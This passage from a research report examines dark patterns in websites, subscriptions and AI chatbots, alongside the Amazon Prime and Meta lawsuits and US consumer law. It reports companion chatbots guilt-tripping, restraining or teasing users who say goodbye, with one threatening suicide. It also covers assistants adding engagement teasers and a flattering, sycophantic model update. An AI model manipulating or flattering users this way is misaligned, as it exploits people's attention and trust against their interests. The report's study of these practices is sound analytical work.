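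The models in the training experiments were also much smaller than those most people use. A more capable model might more reliably follow instructions to be truthful, but it might also be better at identifying which users will reward a lie.

Outsiders can rarely tell which rewards shaped a commercial model. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy through training only because the developers of their three models had published so much. Some developers have retrained chatbots on feedback from live users, according to public accounts cited by Williams and colleagues. The public learned only after the ChatGPT update had gone wrong that thumbs-up ratings had become an additional reward.

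## Audits of websites, apps and companion chatbots

Auditors use a finished product as a customer would and record what it does. Unlike researchers who train a model themselves, they don't know what behaviour was rewarded. But they need no help from the firm, so they can examine products whose makers would never let them run an experiment.

The audit method depends on the product. For websites, a crawler (a program that opens pages automatically) lets a small team cover thousands of shops. Regulators' staff usually visit fewer sites and answer a fixed list of questions about each. To audit a chatbot, researchers send it prepared messages and classify the replies.

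### A crawl of 11,000 shops

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), the largest early count of dark patterns, covered 11,286 English-language shopping sites selected from a list of 361,102 popular websites. A crawler imitated a shopper by opening product pages, adding items to the basket and going to the checkout, and it saved the text it found along the way. Software then grouped similar phrases, such as "only 2 left" and "only 5 left", so the researchers could read the groups instead of every page.

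*Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) summarises a study that found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, or 11.1% of those examined. Popular shops were more likely to have them. The researchers also identified 22 companies that supplied such features ready-made, so a shop could add a countdown timer without designing one.

The crawler used in "Dark Patterns at Scale" analysed only text, so it would have missed visual tricks such as a reject button in pale grey. It also stopped before paying, so it could not detect obstacles to cancelling. The study's finding that 11.1% of shopping sites used dark patterns is therefore a minimum, and it describes those sites as they were in 2019.

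### What regulators found by hand

Manual counts have been much higher. In the European Commission's 2022 behavioural study of dark patterns, researchers posing as customers examined 75 websites and apps popular in the European Union and found at least one on 97% of them.

Two international networks of regulators ran coordinated checks, or sweeps, in the same week of early 2024. The Global Privacy Enforcement Network's *GPEN Sweep 2024* (2024) covered 899 websites and 111 apps. Staff from 26 privacy authorities tried to make privacy choices, find the privacy policy, log out and delete an account, and they met at least one dark pattern on 97% of the sites and apps. In the other sweep, 27 consumer authorities checked 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions and found at least one possible dark pattern on about 76%. When the FTC announced both results, it wrote only that the sites "may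 use" such designs.

| Count | What the auditors examined | How they looked | Share with at least one dark pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues, 2019 | 11,286 English-language shops | Crawler reading text up to the checkout | 11% |
| European Commission, 2022 | 75 popular websites and apps | By hand | 97% |
| Consumer regulators, 2024 | 642 sellers of subscriptions | By hand | 76% |
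| Privacy regulators, 2024 | 1,010 websites and apps | By hand, on privacy choices | 97% |

### Why the counts run from a tenth to nearly all

Much of the gap comes from how the auditors defined dark patterns. The privacy regulators included any privacy policy that was longer than 3,000 words or hard to read, and 89% of policies met at least one of those criteria. Some firms may have been trying to hide something, but others may have been legally cautious, and the regulators concede that the law can require precise wording, which adds length. Their other categories were much rarer. They found nagging in 14% of their interactions and demands for unnecessary personal information in 21%.

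The number of things an auditor looks for matters too. Suppose a site has an 11% chance of failing any one check, and the checks are independent. The chance that it fails at least one of *n* checks is then:

1 − 0.89^*n*

If each check independently flagged 11% of sites, 10 checks would flag 69% of sites at least once, and 30 would flag 97%. A longer questionnaire could therefore move the count from one end of the published range to the other without any site behaving worse. Questionnaires could be much longer than this, since *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) lists 68 types of dark pattern.

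The samples also differ. Mathur and colleagues included thousands of small shops, while the Commission chose popular sites. The consumer regulators looked only at subscriptions, where sellers can also hide renewal and cancellation terms. In the privacy sweep, each authority picked industries that suited its own priorities, and two authorities may have examined the same site.

The privacy sweep's narrower results are more informative than the 97% figure. On 55% of the sites and apps, staff could not find out how to delete an account. Among those that asked for a privacy choice, 57% made the less private option more prominent. And 9% demanded more personal information to delete an account than to open one.

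Counting sites doesn't measure how often people encounter these designs. If one shop in ten has a false timer, and that shop gets half of all visits, people encounter the timer on half of all visits. Sweeps can also undercount the designs. The privacy regulators spent only a short time on each site, so they would have missed most prompts that return week after week, and they did not look for algorithms that steer people without any visible trick.

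### A walk through five companion apps

A newer audit, *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), covers companion apps. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues listed more than 130 of them and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise their companion: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

One researcher followed the same script in every app: open an account, create a character, try every feature, buy in-app currency and a subscription, then go through the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it would send. Two researchers then studied the recordings of each app independently and compared notes.

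All five apps had substantial dark patterns aimed at raising spending or engagement. The team recorded 87 cases in which an app hid, delayed or distorted information, and disagreed about four of them. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opened a chat, and suggested similar characters whenever the user closed a chat. Linky had slot-machine games and sent unprompted messages from what looked like other people. Nomi had no games, levels or shop, so a companion app can evidently find customers without them.

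After the first round, the team dropped questions that had produced few or no findings. This is reasonable for describing the apps in detail, but it biases the final checklist towards problems the team had already seen, so the total of 87 cannot be used to compare these apps with other software.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Rauh and colleagues mostly examined screens and menus. De Freitas and colleagues, who ran the Jessie chatbot experiment described earlier, also audited what companion chatbots write when a user tries to leave. They held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye randomly chosen from a prepared list (such as "I think I'll log off now") and saved the reply. Two people then sorted the replies and agreed on almost all of them.

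PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, an app built around mental health and well-being, gave none. News reports usually give an overall figure of 37.4%, which is the average without Flourish. Across all 1,200 goodbyes, the share was 31%.

The researchers sent every goodbye themselves, simulating departing users, but the apps and their replies were real. People have often misunderstood this. An abstract of the paper called the goodbyes "real farewells", and the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) described conversations in which users announced that they were leaving. De Freitas's summary from April 2026 accurately calls the exercise an audit of leading apps.

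In a separate preliminary study of real users, nearly a quarter of the users of three companion apps said goodbye before leaving. So even on PolyBuzz, most sessions probably end without a goodbye that the chatbot could answer with a plea to stay.

The conversations were also very short, and the researchers opened a new account or chat each time. This makes the result more striking in one way, because the apps resisted the departure of users they had barely interacted with, but the study doesn't show what happens after months of use. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them shared parts of their chat histories. Companions coaxed these users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the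 relationship. Chen and Hiniker found some participants through their public posts about their companions, and people with dramatic stories may post more, so the interviews show that such behaviour happens to real users but not how common it is.

### What the pleas gain and cost a firm

De Freitas and colleagues tested the replies in three preregistered experiments with a total of 3,458 American participants, slightly more than the 3,300 in the abstract. The table combines the audit with two of the experiments. The last two columns show average answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 1,137 people who read a short exchange on a fictional app.

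| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed afterwards | Intention to quit the app | Intention to speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | n/a | 16 seconds | 46 | 35 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect: leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 | 62 |
| Pressure to respond: questions that demand an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 | 52 |
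| Fear of missing out: a hint of something more | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint: the user may not go | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 | 67 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

The widely quoted finding that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14 times" refers to the number of messages people sent after a hint. On average, they sent 3.6 further messages after the hint and 0.23 after a plain farewell. The ratio is so large because almost nobody answers a plain farewell.

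Part of that effect comes from politeness, since people usually wait when someone says they have one more thing to tell them. In conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the researchers judged that 43% of participants were answering politely. One offered to come back after eight in the evening. Guilt did not explain any of the extra engagement, even after replies that seemed written to cause it. The researchers had expected this because few people feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier.

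Another of the experiments, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a plain farewell after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well at both lengths. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57, which supports the earlier finding that people did not stay for pleasure. Both conversations were much shorter than a long relationship, so the experiment can't rule out that guilt works better on people attached to their companion.

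The backlash against the firm depends heavily on the tactic. Pleading and restraint made people much keener to quit and to warn others, and more inclined to think that the company deserved to be sued. The hint kept people longest and had no detectable effect on any of these measures. A product team that tested every reply for both time spent and intention to quit would therefore choose the hint. Premature exit caused almost as little backlash, and it was the most common tactic in the audit. We would expect this pattern if firms had selected their replies by testing, though it could have other explanations.

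De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation by a hint. His own data are less clear, since participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a plain farewell but were no more inclined to quit because of it. People seem to partly notice the manipulation and not mind it much. They might mind more after repeated hints, especially if the "one more thing" were never worth hearing, but each participant read only one exchange and had no real app to quit. De Freitas's 2026 summary adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay because they are curious, so recognising the manipulation may offer some protection.

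### Dark patterns in general assistants

For chatbots more broadly, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, drew up a list of 37 dark patterns. Their report, for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, covers both companion apps and general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They collected patterns from earlier research on websites, games and robots, kept those that could apply to a chatbot, and sorted them into five groups:

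| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Exploiting data and memory | Making it hard to delete an account |
| Misleading information | A chatbot that claims to be a therapist |
| Engagement at the expense of autonomy | Replika's rewards for logging in every day |
| False social and emotional connection | A companion that says it "watched" a film |
| Pressure to spend money | Blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying users can open |

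Some of their best examples come from ordinary assistants. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session. In that prompt, the button to keep chatting was large and black, while the option to leave was small plain text reading "This was helpful". ChatGPT has also ended answers with teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is", the same technique as the companion's hint.

The list describes what could go wrong, not how often it does. Joshi and colleagues present their examples as illustrations, since a chatbot may answer differently next time. They say they have no evidence that any company yet targets users when they are vulnerable, which is one of the patterns on the list. The list is also so broad that it includes hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, although a firm gains nothing obvious from most of them. Calling these dark patterns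 makes it harder to tell a faulty product from one that works against its user.

Auditors who count engagement tactics in AI assistants have to distinguish them from ordinary helpfulness. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test in which an AI model judges conversations, counts cliffhangers and guilt about the user's absence. It also counts "I'm here whenever you need me" and "Feel free to reach out anytime", which can also be ordinary politeness. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) includes wordy answers and excessive follow-up questions. An auditor needs to know what the user wanted before classifying a follow-up question, which may be padding when someone asks for a capital city but essential when they ask about chest pain.

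Other rules are easier to apply. *AI Watchdog*, a 2026 project on warning users about manipulation during a chat, counts giving one option several sentences and the other only one as a sign of brand bias. This rule would have caught much of what the chatbots did in the bookshop experiment, where sponsored titles got far longer descriptions. A seller could evade it by making the descriptions equally long and slanting their content.

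A test designed for one kind of chatbot can also miss manipulation by another kind. Kran and colleagues left confirm-shaming out of *DarkBench* because it was hard to measure and, in their view, chatbots rarely used anything like it. But on the five companion apps with manipulative replies, about 8% of goodbyes drew a reply implying that the user was neglecting the chatbot.

### Why an app pleads, and how much harm it does

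A chatbot may plead with users because its developer instructed it to, because its training rewarded long conversations, or because it is imitating love stories in its training text. On Character.ai, where users can create characters, a user may have written a possessive one because such characters are popular. The chatbot's reply would look the same in an audit whatever the cause. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open and say it is unclear whether designers know how common the replies are.

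None of Flourish's 200 replies was manipulative, so its true rate is probably below 2%. This shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But Flourish may differ from the other apps in its underlying model and instructions as well as its aims, so the comparison doesn't establish that the other apps' aims cause their manipulative replies. Those five apps all sell companionship, yet their rates ranged from 13.5% to 59%, so whatever pressure that business model creates doesn't determine the rate by itself.

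Outsiders could narrow down why a companion app's characters plead with users to stay by sending the same goodbyes from free and paid accounts, or before and after the app changes how it charges. If the pleas are meant to let the app show more ads, subscribers who see no ads should get fewer pleas, but payment should make no difference if the pleas result from how the characters are written.

Harm is even harder to infer from a count of replies. An extra minute of chat does most people very little harm, and someone who enjoys a melodramatic companion may not be harmed at all. The threat of suicide that Chen and Hiniker report could distress a user far more than a hint about "one more thing", yet an audit that counts replies would give the two equal weight. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare those whose chatbot urges them to stay against those whose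 chatbot says goodnight. To learn why a chatbot urges users to stay, they would need the firm's instructions to the model, the rewards used in training and the results of the firm's A/B tests.

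## Company documents, court cases and business models

Courts can make a firm hand over targets, memos and test results that outside auditors lack. In lawsuits over Amazon's Prime subscription and over social media, such records show which metrics managers tracked and which fixes they rejected. They can be used to test the theory that sales and engagement targets lead firms to design products that work against users.

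### Signing up for Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime gives subscribers fast delivery, video and other benefits for $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) puts total subscription fees at $25 billion a year. It alleges that Amazon judged the department running Prime by the number of Prime subscribers.

According to the complaint, a page interrupted shoppers on their way to the checkout with a large orange button, which in 2018 read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a free Prime trial that turned into a paid subscription unless the customer cancelled. To refuse, shoppers had to find a small blue link reading "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price and renewal terms were in small print at the bottom of the page. Amazon enrolled people who clicked the orange button even if they then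 bought nothing.

Another version of the checkout preselected free same-day delivery, which came with a Prime trial. The payment page didn't mention Prime, although Amazon would later charge the card chosen there. The total on the last page left out the subscription price. In a later version, shoppers who had added the trial could remove it only by opening a small quantity box and choosing "Delete".

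Luguri and Strahilevitz tested two of these techniques on their identity-theft protection plan. Moving the price into small grey type doubled acceptance of the plan, so Amazon's small print plausibly had a large effect too.

### How fixes fared against subscription targets

Amazon employees began warning company leaders about accidental sign-ups as early as 2016, according to the FTC. One document described the contrast between the orange button and the blue link as "misdirection". Employees also called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

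The FTC alleges that Amazon managers considered and rejected fixes for unintended Prime sign-ups several times. In 2018 Neil Lindsay, the executive then in charge of Prime, ordered a "deep dive" into the problem but declined to make changes that would have prevented it. A 2019 memo listed "customers sign up without knowing they did" as a customer problem. Another executive, Russell Grandinetti, discussed that memo with Lindsay and others on 17 June 2019. He allegedly told staff not to address the problem unless they could also maintain subscriber numbers.

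That condition was almost impossible to meet. If 10 of every 100 new members joined by accident, a fix that prevented every accidental sign-up would leave 90, which would count as a loss under the target. In December 2020, Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, a vice-president overseeing Prime, allegedly took part in a decision to reverse changes that would have helped prevent accidental sign-ups. Staff wrote in one memo that Amazon had decided against "clarifying" the sign-up process because doing so would cause a "shock" to business performance.

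Amazon measured accidental sign-ups. It asked people why they had cancelled, and in September 2020 it estimated how many members didn't know they had subscribed. The multitask model explains neglect by assuming that a firm can't measure the task it neglects, so Amazon's case is closer to Inderst and Ottaviani's model of misselling, in which a firm knowingly tolerates some bad sales because preventing them would cost it more. Better measurement would not have been enough to protect customers, because the department's success still depended on the subscriber count.

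The feared "shock" doesn't show how many sign-ups were accidental, because a clearer page may also put off some people who would have been glad to have Prime. Amazon's estimates would help separate the two groups, but they are redacted in the public version of the complaint.

### Cancelling Prime

Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's epic. Customers had to find the process, which the FTC says Amazon made difficult, and then go through several pages of offers to stay. PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers* explains that they had to confirm on three pages that they wanted to leave. Customer service staff could cancel a membership by phone, but the FTC says company policy required them to send callers to the online process.

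Some customers also wrongly believed they had finished cancelling, according to the FTC's trial brief, as summarised in MLex's *US FTC files trial brief in 'dark patterns' case against Amazon* (2025). Chetty and Schaffner's tests on a copy of Amazon's shop found the same mistake.

Amazon employees had designed simpler ways to cancel, but the executives allegedly did not adopt them. The FTC formally demanded information from Amazon in March 2021 and June 2022. By late 2022, Amazon had dropped two of the disputed checkout designs, and shortly before the FTC sued in 2023, it substantially changed the cancellation process for at least some members. This timing is consistent with Inderst and Ottaviani's model, which predicts that a seller will raise its standards as punishment becomes more likely. But Amazon changed its checkout often, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

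### The $2.5 billion settlement

A jury trial began on 22 September 2025, and the FTC and Amazon settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Lindsay and Ghani paid nothing, but they must comply with the order for three years.

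The FTC says the order requires Amazon to:

- provide a clear button for declining Prime, without wording such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping"
- disclose the price, billing dates, renewal terms and cancellation procedure during sign-up
- let people cancel easily, by the same method they used to join
- pay for an independent supervisor to monitor the refunds.

Eligible Amazon customers could receive up to $51 each from the settlement (Dabo, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5bn over Prime sign-up and cancellation practices*). The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Amazon said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*).

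The FTC uses an estimate of about 35 million for everyone affected by either unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. Willkie describes all of these people as unknowingly enrolled, but the number who joined by accident may be much smaller.

The $2.5 billion settlement equals about five weeks of Prime fees at the 2023 rate. Whether it would deter a similar firm depends on how much the disputed designs earned. At $14.99 a month, 35 million people would have paid that amount in a little under five months. The FTC has not published how long they stayed subscribed against their wishes on average, but if it was longer than that, the designs brought in more than the settlement cost, even without counting members' extra purchases.

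### Engagement goals and teenagers

Since the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked Facebook research in 2021, thousands of American families, schools and states have sued social media companies. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says the states relied heavily on research and messages from inside Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

Some of these records include targets for how much time users spend on a product. Reuters reported from a Los Angeles trial in February 2026 that the plaintiff's lawyer had presented emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, aimed to increase time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that the company had since changed its approach. The emails are good evidence that Meta once pursued screen time as a goal in itself, but they are too old to establish what its teams aim for now.

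In November 2025, Reuters described court filings about Project Mercury, a study Meta began in 2020 with the research firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of burying evidence of harm, while Meta says the study's method was flawed. The result is credible because published experiments have also found that people feel slightly better after deactivating Facebook, but a one-week break provides little evidence about the effects of years of use.

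### Verdicts, settlements and appeals

The Los Angeles case was the first of thousands of similar claims to reach a jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley G.M., said the design of Instagram and YouTube had harmed her mental health. Snapchat's and TikTok's owners settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the $6 million award consisted of $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 in punitive damages against YouTube.

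In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube appealed by mid-July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

| Case | Outcome | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley G.M. against Meta and Google | $6 million verdict, March 2026 | Both companies appealed in July 2026 |
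| Second Los Angeles test case | Plaintiff dropped his claims against Meta without payment | Google, TikTok and Snap settled privately |
| New Mexico against Meta | $375 million penalty, March 2026, and $567 million to remedy harm, August 2026 | Meta said it would appeal the August ruling |
| 29 states against Meta | Settlement of up to about $18 billion, August 2026 | Judge approved it |

A New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation. In a second phase, a judge ruled that Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that the money he ordered Meta to pay includes $420 million for treatment. He also ordered new safeguards, but they cover only children in New Mexico and have no deadline, according to PBS's *A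 New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

The second test plaintiff in Los Angeles withdrew his claims against Meta days before jury selection. Legal observers quoted in the Daily Journal article *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* think such early results are better evidence of legal tactics than of how the remaining cases will end.

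### A limit that depends on rivals

The 29 states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Meta settled eight days later, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, and the deal also covers states that had sued separately and states that had not sued. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for under-18s and a block from midnight to 6am, both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers and silence most notifications during school hours.

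Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay or choose a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm, but they or a parent must select these options. The default effect suggests that few will. The same effect should help the time limit last, because it is on by default.

In its announcement, Meta (2026) puts the total payment at about $18 billion over ten years, of which about $12.7 billion is guaranteed. The remaining $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour per app and the night block lengthens. The guaranteed money averages $1.27 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

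Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". Ichihashi and Kim call this business stealing, and their model also supports a separate limit for each app. Meta has an obvious interest in restrictions on its competitors, but its argument on this point matches the theory.

### The companies' defence

Meta told the Oakland jury that its safety practices were the best in the industry, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. In 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which make teenagers' Instagram profiles private by default and restrict the content they see. Google objected to the Los Angeles verdict by calling YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The claim against YouTube concerned compulsive use, which a streaming service can also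 encourage, though YouTube may well differ from Instagram in how much it exposes teenagers to comparison with their friends.

Meta's main defence concerns causation. After the verdict it said that "Teen mental health is profoundly complex", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*. The experiments on deactivating apps give this defence some support, since the average gain in well-being was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. But the average effect can be small even if a few people are severely harmed. If an app worsened the mental health of 2% of its users by two standard deviations and affected nobody else, the average effect would be only 0.04 standard deviations. An average also can't establish whether design substantially contributed to one woman's problems, which is what the jury had to decide.

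Meta also argues that content, not the design of its apps, caused her harm, according to Legal Examiner's *Google settles with school district as Meta appeals landmark verdict*. The distinction matters because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately based its case on how Meta designed and maintained its products. In practice, content and design are hard to separate, because endless scrolling wouldn't hold people's attention for long if the posts were dull, and the ranking system determines which posts a teenager sees. An experiment could isolate part of the effect of design by showing two groups the same posts and turning off autoplay for one group.

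### How AI firms earn money

AI companies earn money from similar chatbots in different ways. In February 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude is a space to think* that its assistant would stay free of adverts and that the company would rely on business contracts and subscriptions. It argued that adverts would give it a reason to prolong conversations, when the most useful one may be short. A subscription removes advertisers' influence over what the assistant recommends. But, as in the example of the film service, it still rewards the firm for keeping customers, including those who have forgotten that they are paying.

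OpenAI sells subscriptions too, and in January 2026 it announced a test of adverts for American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, it promised to label adverts, keep them separate from answers, never let them influence what ChatGPT writes, and not sell users' data to advertisers. If OpenAI keeps these promises, it avoids the worst practice in the bookshop experiment, where the chatbot used its descriptions to sell products. It would still earn more when people see more adverts, which gives it a reason to want more conversations.

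OpenAI has also charged commission. When it introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said merchants would pay a fee on each sale and products available this way would get no preference in the results. However, when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered the new checkout. This might give shoppers a quicker purchase, but it could also allow commission to affect the advice they get.

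Unlike chatbots, personal agents can act without waiting for a question. OpenAI offers paying subscribers agents that can browse, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, has a rival agent called Muse. Someone who delegates a purchase may never see the alternatives, so biased advice would be harder for her to notice than for the runner who asked a chatbot about shoes.

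### Stated goals and internal metrics

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. It also wrote that it watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful.

In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that competition was intense and set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, the *New York Times* reported the following month. The newspaper also found that OpenAI had counted a higher rate of daily return in favour of the flattering GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. A target for daily users doesn't contradict the promise about time, because people can return more often without staying longer. But return visits are also engagement, and people may come back for flattery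 as well as for help. OpenAI could offer stronger evidence that it serves users by publishing how often they complete the task they came for.

### Documents chosen by opponents

Most of these records became public because a plaintiff's lawyers or a whistleblower selected them. Large companies produce many careless messages, and lawyers look for the worst. Memos from teams that fixed a problem without argument rarely become exhibits. The documents can therefore show that Amazon's managers discussed accidental sign-ups, but not how often firms put a target above their customers' interests.

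Firms can also withhold records. The FTC accused Amazon of wrongly claiming legal privilege over documents. The judge in Oakland raised concerns about how Meta handled privilege before she approved the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Both companies settled during their trials, so neither jury heard all the evidence or the full defence.

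A manager's motive is also poor evidence of a design's effect. An email in which a manager asks for longer visits doesn't show that a feature lengthened them, or that the extra minutes hurt anyone. Amazon's records come closer to showing a design's effect than most, because staff had asked customers whether they meant to join.

Meta's settlement may produce better evidence on teenagers. The company must share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, though users who consent may differ from those who refuse. Florida is not on Meta's list of participating states, so researchers could also compare its teenagers with Georgia's before and after the settlement's limits begin, allowing for Florida's own restrictions on social media.

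## Consumer protection law in force and how well it works

Amazon settled before a jury could decide how hard a firm may make it to leave a subscription. The legal limit differs by country, and often by which of several overlapping laws a regulator uses. To compare these laws, suppose the film service lets people join in two clicks but puts them through a cancellation maze when they want to leave. They have to find a link in a sub-menu, turn down three offers and then telephone during office hours.

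### Deception and unfairness in American law

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Unfairness and deception have separate tests, and a practice that meets either one is unlawful.

The FTC's 1983 policy statement divides deception into three elements. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead the consumer. Second, the consumer must be acting reasonably. If the seller targets a particular group, the FTC takes that group's point of view, and a practice can qualify if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. Third, the statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people do about the product.

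If the film service's sign-up page promises "cancel anytime", the cancellation maze probably meets all three. A reasonable customer would expect to be able to cancel on the website at any hour. Exit terms also seem to matter to people who know about them, since fewer of the European newspaper's readers took up a trial when the offer stated that it would renew automatically. But if the page says clearly, beside the price, that members must telephone to cancel, the deception case is much weaker, even though cancelling is just as hard.

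A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) sets out that a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

In the earlier example, a hidden cancel button cost the average customer up to 43 in unwanted fees, or as much as 43 million across a million customers, which looks substantial. Avoidability is harder to establish. The firm will argue that anyone can call to cancel, and the statute doesn't specify whether a customer who keeps putting off the call could reasonably have avoided the loss. The FTC would have a stronger case with evidence that people called and couldn't get through.

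The firm can also claim that the customer benefits, because one of its three offers may be a discount the customer wants. In its 2026 notice, the FTC asks how many customers accept such offers, how much they save and how much longer cancelling takes for those who refuse. The answers could justify one page of offers but would be unlikely to justify the telephone call.

Section 5 of the FTC Act is a weak deterrent on its own. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way to get refunds for consumers, and the agency can generally fine a firm only for breaking an earlier order or a more specific rule.

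### The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act

Congress passed a more specific law, ROSCA, in 2010. The law followed a Senate inquiry into three companies that signed people up to membership clubs just after they had bought something elsewhere, using card numbers the shops had passed on. According to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026), the practice brought in more than $1 billion, and customers asked their banks to reverse 1.4 million charges between 2006 and 2008.

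ROSCA banned shops from passing on card details in this way. It also set three conditions for online sales with a "negative option", a contract term that lets the seller treat a customer's silence as agreement to pay. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the seller must disclose all material terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges.

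The maze seems to fail the third condition, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that it misled or injured anyone. But the Act doesn't define "simple". Requiring someone who joined in two clicks to cancel by phone clearly isn't simple, but a sub-menu and one page of offers could be argued either way. Firms that breach ROSCA can face civil penalties as well as refunds. Deceptive Design's *Section 4 of ROSCA* lists a case against Vonage, a telephone company, for failing to provide a simple way to cancel, and a $10 million settlement with the children's learning service ABCmouse. In the Amazon case, a judge ruled against the company on some ROSCA claims a few days before the trial.

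New cases look much like the old ones. In January 2026 the FTC accused JustAnswer, a site that sells answers from experts, of advertising access for $1 to $5 and then charging up to $125 a month. Rijo reports that the monthly fee allegedly appeared in smaller type between the card-details boxes and the confirm button. In July the agency sued Genesis Tech over a network of apps. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a $1.99 charge that became $45 a month and a cancel button that did not work.

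Complaints to the FTC about negative options, such as subscriptions that renew unless cancelled, rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. People may simply have more subscriptions now or be more willing to complain. But the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) was in force throughout, and the rise suggests that existing law is not enough.

Card networks also set rules. Since April 2020, Visa has required merchants who offer free trials to send customers a cancellation link at least seven days before the first full charge. Such a link would let the film service's trial customers bypass the maze, and would arrive when they had a reason to use it. The rule does less for people who have been paying for years.

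### Why the click-to-cancel rule fell

The FTC also has a Negative Option Rule from 1973. It applies only to plans in which a seller announces each shipment of goods and sends it unless the customer refuses, as book clubs used to do. FTC staff estimated that the rule covered about 25 sellers.

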